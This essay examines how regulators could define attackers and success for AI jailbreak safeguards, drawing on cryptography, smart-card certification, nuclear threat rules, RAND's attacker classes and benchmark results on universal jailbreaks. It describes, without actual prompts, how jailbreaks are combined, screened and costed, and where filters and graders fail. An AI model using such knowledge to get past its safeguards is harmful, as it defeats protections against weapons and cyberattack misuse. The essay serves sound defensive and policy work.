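Success is harder to define for an attack on an AI safeguard than for an attack on encryption. The referee in the encryption game knows how the coin landed, so nobody can dispute who won, but "harmful output" has no formal definition. Nguyen and colleagues found that two judges can disagree widely about the same attack. Harm also depends on what the reader already knows, and ten innocuous answers can add up to a dangerous one. A rule-writer can make the rules exact again by fixing a list of requests and a marking scheme. But the result then covers only those requests, and an attacker can also win by fooling the marker with text that is of no use to a criminal.

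Cryptographers can choose an attacker's goal so modest that preventing it also prevents all the worse ones. Rule-writers also can't use this method for a filter, because the modest goal would be to learn anything at all about the forbidden subject, and a chatbot that withheld all information relevant to nerve agents couldn't help anybody with their chemistry homework.

In cryptography, a reduction proves that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a problem that people have long failed to solve, such as factoring large numbers. No such proof is known for jailbreaking a given chatbot. Cryptographers design a scheme around a hard problem from the start, whereas developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well on examples, and nobody understands the result well enough to base a proof on it. The only evidence that a filter is strong is that people have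 attacked it and failed.

Evidence from failed attacks has little time to build up for a chatbot. Everyone who uses AES uses the same algorithm, so every failed attack since 2001 is evidence that it is secure. A chatbot's record starts when the developer first lets people attack it, and much of that record stops applying when the developer changes the model or the filter.

**The margin.** Take a filter that lets a harmful request through once in 10,000 tries. Suppose that the tries are independent and cost the attacker 5 cents each. On average the attacker needs 10,000 tries, which cost $500. In the cryptographer's units the filter provides log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. An attacker with ten times the money removes 3.3 bits from the filter just as from the cipher, but here that is a quarter of the total:

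| Attacker's budget | Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1,000 | 10% |
| $500 | 10,000 | 63% |
| $5,000 | 100,000 | more than 99.99% |

The attacker's budget can determine whether a filter passes, though it hardly matters when choosing a cipher. If the rule-writer expects an attacker with $50 and the real one has $5,000, a filter that would usually hold against the expected attacker will almost certainly fail against the real one. These figures are invented, and researchers have found that the costs of real jailbreaks vary a great deal.

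Developers can multiply the margin by stacking safeguards if the layers fail independently. Two layers that each fail once in 100 tries would then together fail once in 10,000, and a third such layer would make it once in a million and raise the attacker's average cost to $50,000. But independence is a strong assumption. A heavily disguised request may get past the input filter, the model's own refusals and the output filter for the same reason, and attackers who can adapt will look for such requests. Extra layers are still worth having, but developers should not multiply their failure rates without testing the whole stack.

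Developers have more control over the price of a try. Suppose that the company in this example closes an account after 50 suspicious requests, and that a new account costs the attacker $20. Then 10,000 tries take 200 accounts, and the average cost rises from $500 to $4,500 without any change to the filter. Unlike using a longer key, closing accounts harms some legitimate users, who will lose theirs by mistake.

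### Proofs that some filters cannot work

Reductions can also show what a defence cannot do. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses them to prove limits on filters that sit outside a model. Shafi Goldwasser co-wrote the paper. In 1982, she and Silvio Micali introduced the idea of security behind the encryption game.

Ball and colleagues' main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts. The filter's builders can query the model as often as they like but can't look inside it. The filter must let innocent prompts through, and these vary widely. The theorem says that for any such supply of innocent prompts, there is some model and some way of generating attack prompts for which filtering fails. The attack prompts draw harmful answers from the model and take about as little computing to produce as innocent ones, and no filter can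 tell the two apart if it runs much faster than the model.

The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist, which are quick to set but take a fixed amount of time to solve, however many processors the solver has. Some of the paper's other results instead assume *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, or *public-key encryption*, which lets anybody encrypt a message that only the holder of a secret key can read. "Polynomial time" is the usual formal stand-in for "any practical amount of computing".

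| Safeguard | What it can't do, for some models | Limit on the filter | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Tell attack prompts from innocent ones | Must run much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Prompt filter, when the attacker and the model share a secret key | The same | Any polynomial time | One-way functions |
| Prompt filter, when the model has a public key that the filter also knows | The same | Any polynomial time | Public-key encryption |
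| Output filter | Tell harmful answers from safe ones | Polynomial time, even if longer than the model takes | Time-lock puzzles |
| Filter that rewrites prompts | Make attack prompts harmless | Efficient, and restricted to certain edits | A watermark that survives those edits |

The last row connects two safeguards that people usually discuss separately. If somebody invents a watermark that survives paraphrasing, then for some models there are also attack prompts that survive a filter that paraphrases them. (Watermarks have an impossibility theorem of their own.)

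Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, but their theorems support a narrower claim. Each theorem shows that *some* model exists for which filtering fails, but not that any chatbot on sale is such a model. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. In the second and third rows of the table, the model actively helps the attacker, which is a reasonable worry if someone has tampered with the model but isn't what happens in an ordinary jailbreak. The main theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that uses as much computing as the model, or safeguards that look at what happens inside the model. They object to the more powerful filter because a developer who had one, and trusted it, could use it in place of the model.

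They defend contrived examples by pointing to cryptography's history, in which flaws that looked artificial have later turned up in real attacks. Their example is the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, through a weakness that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This history is a good reason to take the theorems seriously as a warning, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how likely a particular filter is to fail next year.

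Under the theorems' assumptions, no low-compute prompt filter works for every model, so a rule cannot sensibly require one. A developer has to test a filter with the model it will protect, and test them again when either changes.

### A claim can be useful without a proof

Even without definitions, reductions or a margin, a developer could make a claim with the same structure as the cryptographer's (*t*, *q*, *ε*) statement. For example, it could state that no team of two professionals with a month, $20,000 and 50,000 requests will get usable answers to more than 5% of a given list of harmful requests.

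Nobody can prove such a claim about a trained model, but one team can refute it, even with a new trick. If the developer had claimed only that the filter "withstands known jailbreaks", a new trick would not refute the claim.

Cryptographers also rely on claims that they have tested but not proven. They trust AES because a great many capable people have tried to break it and failed. As Anthropic wrote in its statement, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". AI safeguards differ from AES in this respect only in degree, though the difference is very large.

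Suppose ten teams attack a filter within the stated limits, all ten fail, and they are a random sample of the teams that the rule has in mind. If 26% of such teams could break the filter, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing ten failures in a row, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. So the test shows, with 95% confidence, that no more than about a quarter of such teams would succeed. To bring that figure down to 1%, the developer would need 299 teams to try and all of them to fail. A cipher's *ε* might be one in a trillion, and no test of this kind can show that a filter comes near that. A developer who reports "ten teams tried and none succeeded" should therefore report the 26% as well.

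Mathematics doesn't provide the safety margin here, so the rule-writer has to add it. If the attackers of concern have about $2,000, the rule can require the filter to hold against attackers with $20,000. That covers a tenfold underestimate of their budget or a new tool that makes their work ten times cheaper, but not both.

Rule-writers could also borrow NIST's idea of defining the attacker by a task. A rule might require that the same testers take at least as long to break a new safeguard as to break a named reference system. The UK AI Security Institute already compares models in this way. If better tools speed up both attacks equally, the comparison stays valid and nobody has to revise a dollar budget. But it would also stay valid if both systems could be broken in an afternoon, so the rule would still need a minimum in hours or dollars and a procedure for retiring a reference system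 that falls below it.

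## Attacker classes set by regulators and standards bodies

Nobody can prove that a bank card or a nuclear power plant will withstand every attack. Even so, certifiers and regulators have specified attackers in their rules for decades, either by scoring the effort an attack takes or by describing the people who might carry it out. Rule-writers for AI can borrow from both methods, but scoring suits AI less well because the score depends heavily on how much work it takes to repeat an attack, and anybody can repeat a jailbreak by pasting it.

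### Scoring an attack on a bank card

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of IT products. A laboratory attacks the product, and a certification body checks the laboratory's work. The laboratory rates each successful attack by its *attack potential*, a point score for the effort required. The general method scores five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity (how much access to the product the attacker needs) and equipment.

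*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out a version of the method for smart cards under the European certification scheme. This version replaces the window of opportunity with the number of cards an attacker needs. It also scores every attack in two parts, one for finding the attack and one for repeating it on another card.

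Suppose that somebody works out how to extract the secret key from a payment card. The attack is invented, but the points come from the official table:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 3 | Two days | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient technician | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Documents shared under a confidentiality agreement | 2 | Nothing beyond the finder's instructions | 0 |
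| Access | 20 cards | 1 | One card | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised, costing €50,000 | 3 | The same | 4 |
| Special test versions of the card | Not needed | 0 | – | – |
| Total | | 14 | | 10 |

The two parts add up to 24. If this is the cheapest attack that works, the score decides which attackers the card officially resists. Common Criteria (2022) links those classes of attacker to five levels of testing, named AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5:

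| Score of the cheapest attack | Card resists attackers with a potential of | Highest level it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The invented card passes at AVA_VAN.3 and fails at AVA_VAN.4. A bank that wants better protection can ask for a card certified at a higher level without knowing anything about the attacks.

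The score counts the time an attacker would need, even if the laboratory spent less. ENISA expects the tests on a new chip to take about three person-months at the highest level, and evaluators rarely spend longer than that on an attack. If their measurements show that the full attack would take six months, they can use that figure in the score, but they have to justify the estimate. The developer may challenge the score, and if the two sides can't agree, the certification body decides.

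Laboratories also save time by using special versions of a chip that let them run their own test programs. An ordinary attacker doesn't have these, so the evaluator calculates the score twice and normally uses the lower result. The first calculation estimates the effort an attacker would need without the special version. The second counts what the laboratory actually did and adds as many as nine points for the difficulty of obtaining the special version.

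When testers of an AI safeguard get full knowledge of a filter in place of extra time, the procedure used for smart cards would be useful. Smart card evaluators make a similar trade-off in writing, under a published rule, and the developer can contest it.

A certificate provides little information about attackers above its level. According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators needn't test whether stronger attackers could exploit a weakness, but they do report known weaknesses that a slightly stronger attacker could exploit. In an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation, which covers Basic attackers, the certification body asks for those that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit. An AI developer could similarly report the least demanding jailbreak that its testers found outside the specified limits. The regulator would then know how near the safeguard came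 to failing.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general Common Criteria method doesn't separate finding an attack from repeating it. The smart-card industry made the distinction because banks and other card users needed to know what would happen once somebody published instructions for an attack online.

Finding an attack includes inventing it, building any equipment and showing that it works. The finder is assumed to write a step-by-step script. A different attacker then follows the script on another card, and usually needs less time and skill. ENISA calls this assumption a worst case, since competing criminals may keep their methods secret.

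Time spent repeating an attack earns more points than time spent finding it. Spending just under a month earns three points for finding the attack and six for repeating it. This makes sense because an attack has to be found only once, but a thief with a hundred stolen cards has to repeat it a hundred times. If finding the attack exposes a master key that every card shares, repeating it earns no points.

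A universal jailbreak resembles the master key. Once somebody has found it, other people can use it by copying some text. The smart-card table was never meant for chatbots, but it gives a revealing result for the two systems that, by Davies's figures, took experts 10 minutes and 7 hours to jailbreak. Assume that the experts used public information and an ordinary computer, and that anybody could paste the result:

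| | 10-minute jailbreak | 7-hour jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Finding: time | 0 | 1 |
| Finding: expertise | 5 | 5 |
| Finding: equipment | 1 | 1 |
| Repeating: time and expertise | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating: equipment | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 9 |

The score rose by one point as expert effort rose about fortyfold. Both systems score far below the 16 points needed for the lowest class. Even if the jailbreak had taken experts from several fields more than four months, it would score only 16 under the same assumptions.

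The low scores are a fair warning about what happens once a jailbreak is published. But they are no use for comparing safeguards, because they hide an improvement that matters a great deal to anyone who has to find a jailbreak themselves. An AI rule should therefore measure the effort of finding a jailbreak in hours or dollars, not in wide bands.

A rule should also score finding an attack separately from repeating it. Under the smart-card method, an attack that scores 14 for finding and 10 for repeating gets the same total as one that scores 22 and 2, though the second is much more dangerous once it is public because it is so easy to repeat. A rule could require, for example, that finding a jailbreak take two professionals at least a month, and that a stranger who copies it a week later get nothing useful.

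Developers can do something about the second requirement. ENISA gives the example of a card with its own key, which the issuer deactivates within days of hearing that the card is lost. An attack that takes a week is then "not practical", because the key is worthless by the time the thief gets it. If a card instead holds a key that works across the whole system, an attack can be worth a year's effort. A hosted chatbot is like the first card if its developer notices and blocks new jailbreaks within days, while a downloaded model is like the second because its developer can't block them.

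The smart-card table also gives up to six points when repeating an attack takes more than 100 cards. A rule for chatbots could instead count the accounts that someone repeating an attack would lose to bans.

### Keeping the scores and the list of attacks current

Chip makers, card makers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers maintain a shared list of attack methods for smart cards. Evaluators must consider every method on the list, but they can select the ones that suit the product rather than carry out all of them. The list is a minimum, and ENISA also encourages laboratories and manufacturers to look for new attacks and variants.

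The published list gives only general descriptions, and laboratories get the details from certification bodies. A similar group at GlobalPlatform, an industry association that sets standards for secure chips, makes its members sign a confidentiality agreement. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) describes the group's plans for a catalogue that also covers software attacks. Evaluators would use the catalogue as guidance and could also try other attacks.

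The same attack on the same card scores lower once the technique becomes familiar. When a laboratory invents a new kind of attack, the score at first includes the time and expertise spent inventing it. The certification body later sets a date after which they stop counting, because other attackers can be expected to know the technique. The industry also revises its equipment categories as prices fall. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is currently standard, and anything above €200,000 is "bespoke".

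The experts can update the document whenever they need to, but a new version is not binding until the European Commission adds it to the scheme's regulation. The Commission added an earlier version about three months after national representatives endorsed it.

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482, which set up the European scheme, also limits certificates to five years unless a national authority approves a longer period. That roughly fits cards, since issuers normally replace a generation after three to five years, but it would be far too long for a chatbot. The Swedish scheme has a shorter limit for searches of public vulnerability databases, which the evaluator should repeat if 30 days pass before the final report. A developer could similarly search again for public jailbreaks before each release.

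AI tools could make scores out of date much faster. If an AI assistant let a proficient technician find the attack in the invented card example in less than a day, expertise would fall from five points to two and time from three to one, so the total would drop from 24 to 19. The unchanged card would no longer pass AVA_VAN.3. An assistant that anyone can download would add nothing to the score, because it counts as standard equipment and the attacker already has better equipment. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a "new topic" for the experts who rate software attacks.

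The method already fits connected devices badly. According to O'Donoghue, people apply it to products it was never designed for because they have few accepted alternatives. It concentrates on physical attacks, but attackers usually reach connected devices remotely. Developers also patch those devices regularly. The method also works poorly for attacks with several parts. One attack on a phone's secure area combined four weaknesses, each of which scored only six to eight points for finding. Jailbreaks can be similar, since an attacker may need one trick for the input filter and another for the model's refusals. The score should therefore cover the whole route to a harmful answer.

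### The attacker at a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an attacker, rather than scoring attacks, and requires operators to be able to stop that attacker. The NRC says this description, called the *design basis threat*, has been in the regulations since 1979.

*§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the Code of Federal Regulations describes two versions of the attacker, one for sabotage and one for the theft of nuclear material. The saboteurs are well trained, possibly by the military, and "willing to kill or be killed". They know enough to find the equipment they need to destroy. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, and somebody inside the plant helps them by passing on information or joining the attack. They may come as one group or several, by land or water. Operators also have to plan for an insider acting alone, a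 truck bomb, a boat bomb and a cyberattack.

The public rule doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs. These details are in "adversary characteristics documents", which the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) describes as containing classified and other protected information. Operators use these documents to write each site's security plan, and must defend against the threat with "high assurance" (NRC, 2007).

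The NRC has good reason to keep the numbers secret, because a group that knew how many attackers a plant was ready for could bring more. The case for secrecy is weaker with chatbots, because an attacker can find out how strong a chatbot's safeguards are by trying to jailbreak it, and may lose only an account if the attempt fails. Publishing the attack budget would therefore give away little, and it would let outsiders judge whether the requirement is strict enough. There is more reason to keep secret the exact list of harmful requests used in the test, because a developer that knew the list could train the filter on those requests alone.

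After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered operators in 2003 to defend against a stronger threat. It proposed a new public rule in 2005 and completed it in 2007. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the rule added attackers who are prepared to die and assault teams that arrive by water. The rule covered attacks over the internet but not from the air, even though the 2001 attackers had used aircraft.

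That omission was part of an older dispute about where an operator's duty ends. Another NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, excuses operators from designing their plants to withstand attacks by enemies of the United States. The commission argued that its threat rule should cover only what a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against, and that the military and other federal agencies were responsible for stopping hijacked planes. Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the threat rule in court and lost in 2009.

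Critics also questioned how the NRC had chosen the attackers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that NRC staff had dropped some weapons from their proposals after the industry objected. It warned that this made it look as if the industry had influenced the threat assessment. A regulator may have to consider both what attackers are likely to bring and what operators can afford to stop, but it should publish the two assessments separately. Otherwise nobody can tell whether it set a low limit because the danger is small or because the defence is expensive.

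The NRC does not require operators to stop an aircraft, but they must prepare for one. In 2009 it required them to have procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats and strategies for limiting fires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

AI developers and governments could divide duties in a similar way. It is probably unreasonable to expect a company's filter to hold against a state-backed team for a year. But a nuclear operator can rely on the police and the air force, while no public agency protects a chatbot from a foreign team trying to jailbreak it. A rule that excuses the developer from stopping such a team should specify who will deal with it. The rule could also require the developer to watch for signs of the attack, close the accounts involved and warn the government.

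### RAND's five classes of thief

For AI, the best-known classes of attacker concern people who want to steal a model's weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorts their operations into five classes of "operational capacity", or OC:

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
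| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists in various fields | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The numbers take precedence over the names, so a criminal gang with $10 million belongs above OC3. Attackers in each class can do everything that attackers in the classes below can do. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should probably stop attackers in the matching class.

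To decide what each level requires, the researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. They interviewed 32 experts, some of whom helped estimate how feasible each method was for each class. The experts mostly agreed about the three weakest classes but disagreed much more about the two strongest. A rule based on OC3 is therefore better supported than one based on OC5.

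RAND describes its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but they have spread. The EU code of practice describes thieves who closely match OC3, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a building design that would meet SL5. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five attacker classes to the theft of research ideas.

The classes are a poor fit for jailbreaks. They describe people who have to break into a company, whereas a jailbreaker already has an account, and RAND excludes the misuse of legitimate access from its study. The steps between classes are also too large. Seven hours of expert work and seventy hours would both fit easily within OC2, so a developer could make its chatbot ten times harder to jailbreak without moving up a class.

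Budgets are also misleading for attackers who already have the tools. RAND gives the example of a way into the Chrome browser that is estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that developed one last year can use it again for much less. The smart-card distinction between finding an attack and repeating it therefore applies even to a single attacker. A specification should state whether its budget includes tools and jailbreaks that the attacker already has.

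### Profiles instead of a single scale

Common Criteria adds up different kinds of effort, and RAND puts them on a single scale. Zhang's taxonomy, intended mainly for developers who release their models' weights, keeps them separate. It has six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. One example attacker is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, knows a lot of microbiology, and has several months and the use of a university laboratory, but has less than $1,000 and little skill with AI. Another is a gang of five criminals with better AI skills and up to $1 million, who know little about their target and want results within a week.

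The researcher and the gang might both count as "moderately capable", but they need different tests. The researcher already has the knowledge, so testers should recruit people with expertise in biology and check whether the model helps them with planning. The gang needs facts about its target, so testers should check how much the model speeds up that research.

Zhang would have developers describe their attackers under all six headings in their safety policies, so that they commit to a profile before they test. For each new model, they would then explain how the test reflected each heading, including what tools the testers had, how long they worked, and whether they worked as a team. An independent auditor would check that the test matched the profile. A public registry would hold the dated profiles and, later, the results.

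A developer could still choose an attacker at the start that is easy to defend against. The tiers allow 12,500 different profiles, and nobody can test more than a handful. A regulator would have to name some that every developer must test.

The figures behind the tiers could help with that choice. In a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than about $50,000 in today's money. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. A budget that covers almost every ordinary plot could therefore be far too low for chemical weapons, unless AI makes them much cheaper. Records of such expensive operations are sparse, and Zhang treats the top tier as preliminary.

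The profile also has no headings for what the attacker knows about the safeguard or how many tries they get. These omissions matter little for a downloaded model, which anyone can inspect and query without limit, but a rule-writer would have to add both headings for a hosted chatbot.

Keeping the attributes separate makes it easier to account for AI tools, because a regulator can raise the attacker's skill without changing their money or time. But the attributes aren't independent. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI systems succeeded at more hacking tasks when they had a larger computing budget. An attacker with little skill and $20,000 may now be able to buy some of the skill they lack. A profile that calls an attacker a novice should therefore specify which AI tools they can use and how much they can spend running them.

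## Testing against a fixed set of attacks

A tester can avoid describing an attacker by choosing the attacks in advance. The tester picks harmful requests and ways of disguising them, sends the disguised requests to the model, grades the answers and reports the share of attacks that worked. Anyone with the same files can run the same test on another model.

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, are the best-known early examples. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes HarmBench as a standard framework for comparing automated attacks. JailbreakBench has a fixed list of requests, and researchers who submit an attack to it must publish their prompts. Researchers still use both benchmarks to compare methods, but the results are now weak evidence about a new commercial model, because developers can train on public prompts and tune their models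 to satisfy a public grader. The model safety index that Artificial Analysis introduced on December 1, 2026, in *Toward a safer future* uses five tests, and neither benchmark is among them.

### The FAR.AI suite

The most ambitious recent suite comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. In July 2026 it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards and a leaderboard of models tested against it. To meet the standard, a developer must ensure that no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed kinds reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons.

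The attacks are combinations of the 67 building blocks that Timm and colleagues collected. They drew 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced red-teamer choose another 500. The red-teamer relied on general experience and didn't tailor the choices to any one model.

The harmful requests number 360, with 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are for technical information that is dangerous whoever asks for it, and outside experts reviewed these requests. The other half openly state a harmful aim.

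Sending every request in all 1,500 combinations to four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so Timm and colleagues screened the combinations in three stages. They tried each combination on eight requests per area and kept it if at least four worked. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 other requests and kept those that worked on half. Finally, they tried what was left on all 72 requests and counted any combination that worked on at least 54 (75%) as a universal jailbreak for that model in that area.

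| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Against the two weaker models, the expert's combinations worked far more often than random ones. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Both sets used the same building blocks, so even if a rule requires a model to withstand "publicly known techniques", the share of attacks that work can vary by a factor of ten or more depending on how well the attacker combines those techniques.

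All 360 requests are harmful, so the suite can't measure false positives. Claude Fable 5's outer filters correctly blocked all of them when Timm and colleagues sent them undisguised, but the test can't show how many innocent chemistry questions the same filters would block. Artificial Analysis also tests harmless requests of the same types and combines the two results into one score, giving more weight to refusing the harmful ones. A rule that uses FAR.AI's suite would need a similar test with harmless requests.

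### What the grader misses

An AI grader scored each answer on how fully it complied, whether it stayed on the subject, and how many harmful details from a checklist it contained. An answer had to pass all three tests to count. The grader didn't check whether the details were correct.

To check the grader, FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. These errors make models look safer than they are, and the 75% threshold magnifies the effect. If a jailbreak really works on 90% of requests and the grader misses 23.6% of those successes, the measured rate is about 69%, so the jailbreak falls below the threshold and doesn't count as universal.

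The problem is worst in biology, where the grader missed a third of the successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67%, still below the threshold. This might explain why neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology.

Missed successes probably aren't the whole explanation. The same grader found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an earlier model, Grok 4.3, so it can't miss a third of the successes of every jailbreak. The outer filters of the two newer models also blocked at least 80% of the undisguised biology requests, which suggests their developers had put real work into that area. Still, a regulator should have people read a sample of the answers before accepting "none found" in biology.

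### What it costs to find a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 in the table are averages. FAR.AI divided its spending on testing each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies it spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost in a more careful way, because a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Their imagined attacker tries a combination on eight requests, discards it if fewer than half work, and otherwise tests it on about 100 to make sure that it is reliable. The cost is then approximately

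$$\text{price per try} \times \text{tries per combination} \times \text{combinations per success} \times \text{a correction for near-duplicates}.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a try costs 10 cents and that one combination in ten passes the quick check. The attacker makes 8 tries on every combination and another 95 on those that pass, which averages 17.5 tries, or $1.75, per combination. If one combination in 50 is a universal jailbreak, finding one costs about $88. Without the quick check, the attacker would make 103 tries on every combination, and finding one would cost $515.

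The correction raises the estimate when the successful combinations are all variations on one idea. It is the least convincing part of the formula, because someone who draws at random from this pool will succeed just as quickly whether or not the successes resemble each other. The similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to fix ten similar jailbreaks with one patch.

For the four areas other than biology, this method gives costs of $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions, the dollar amounts changed considerably but the order of the models didn't. The figures are therefore better for ranking models than for setting a minimum price in a rule. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, uses the simple average and gives a cost of $24 for Grok in cyber, while the more careful method gives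 $206. If a rule required a jailbreak to cost at least $100, Grok would fail in cyber under the simple average but pass under the more careful method.

Both calculations also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and neither includes wages. An expert whose combinations work 77% of the time would spend very little on tries, but their time might be expensive. A dollar budget should therefore explicitly cover labour as well as tools.

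### What it means to find nothing

FAR.AI had no successes to divide by for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it calculated a lower bound instead. The same reasoning gave an upper bound of 26% when all ten teams failed to break a filter.

If a tester draws 1,000 combinations independently and at random, and none of them is a universal jailbreak, the 95% upper bound on *p*, the chance of success per draw, is

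$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

That is about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of draws gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*.

An upper bound of 0.3% could still leave many working jailbreaks. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. At that rate, an attacker drawing combinations at random would need about 330 draws on average to find a working jailbreak, but one attacker in ten would succeed within 35.

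The bound also holds only for attacks drawn in the same way from the same building blocks. Against Gemini, random draws succeeded about 2% of the time and the expert's choices 46% of the time, so no calculation based on the random draws could have predicted the expert's rate. The expert's 500 failures against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also useful evidence, but they don't support a similar bound of 0.6%, because one person chose the attacks deliberately and another expert might choose differently.

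FAR.AI uses the rule of three to turn "none found" into "more than $14,200". The figure is the same for every model and area in which the tests found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini. It reflects the amount of testing more than the strength of any model. If FAR.AI had drawn ten times as many combinations and still found nothing, the bound would have been about ten times higher for the same safeguards. The bound also applies to an average, so an individual attacker might spend less.

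### Using a suite as a legal floor

A fixed suite costs much less than hiring experts for weeks. Testers can repeat it after every change to a model, and the results are easier to compare than those of teams with different skills. Timm and colleagues found, for example, that the biology jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but that Grok 4.5 had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four areas.

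Results are comparable only if the tester also fixes the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on one model. Under the original settings, one led by 32 percentage points. When they limited both attacks to five answers per request, which also meant cutting back the leading attack's search, that attack trailed by 50 points.

A fixed set of attacks can catch serious neglect. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Testing for that takes no ingenuity, and a developer could hardly claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

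For this reason a suite makes a good minimum requirement in law. A developer can run the suite before release and know whether its model will pass, which it can't do with a word like "appropriate". FAR.AI built its standard around defences that other companies already use, so a failure shows that a safeguard is worse than it needed to be. The standard also gives "state of the art" a lower limit that a regulator can test. FAR.AI's announcement suggests that governments could require models to meet the standard before buying them. It also describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and a law should treat a pass the same way, without excusing the developer from any stronger test.

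When a rule relies on random draws, a model can also pass by luck. Suppose that one combination in 1,000 is a universal jailbreak for some model. A test of 1,000 randomly drawn combinations would miss every universal jailbreak about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A developer that could retake the test twice and count only its best result would pass about 75% of the time without changing the model. The rule should therefore fix the number of draws, limit retests, and combine the results of every test.

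The rule-writer also has to justify what the suite contains. Maple and colleagues argue that a benchmark for regulatory use must come with an explanation of why it includes or excludes each attack and type of harm, and of what it leaves uncovered. That is good advice, since a developer will otherwise present a pass on five areas as evidence about every area.

### Training to the test

Once developers know which attacks are in a suite, they can train a safeguard to stop those attacks and few others. The score then goes up without much improvement in security.

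It is hard to prove that a developer has done this deliberately, but safeguards often do much worse on unfamiliar prompts. *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails*, by the security vendor F5, reports on a study of filters in which one of the best performers on public tests fell from about 91% accuracy to 33.8% on new prompts. Another filter declined only modestly, but it started at just 56%. F5's own researchers saw a similar pattern when they compared public attacks with new variations on them.

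*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A widely used detector got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data, and zero on 200 examples it hadn't seen. The paper treats this as evidence that the detector had memorised its training data. It may have, but the new examples come from JailbreakBench's list of requests, which seem to be plain rather than disguised. A detector that looks for disguises would miss plain requests even if it had memorised nothing, so the drop to zero probably exaggerates the problem.

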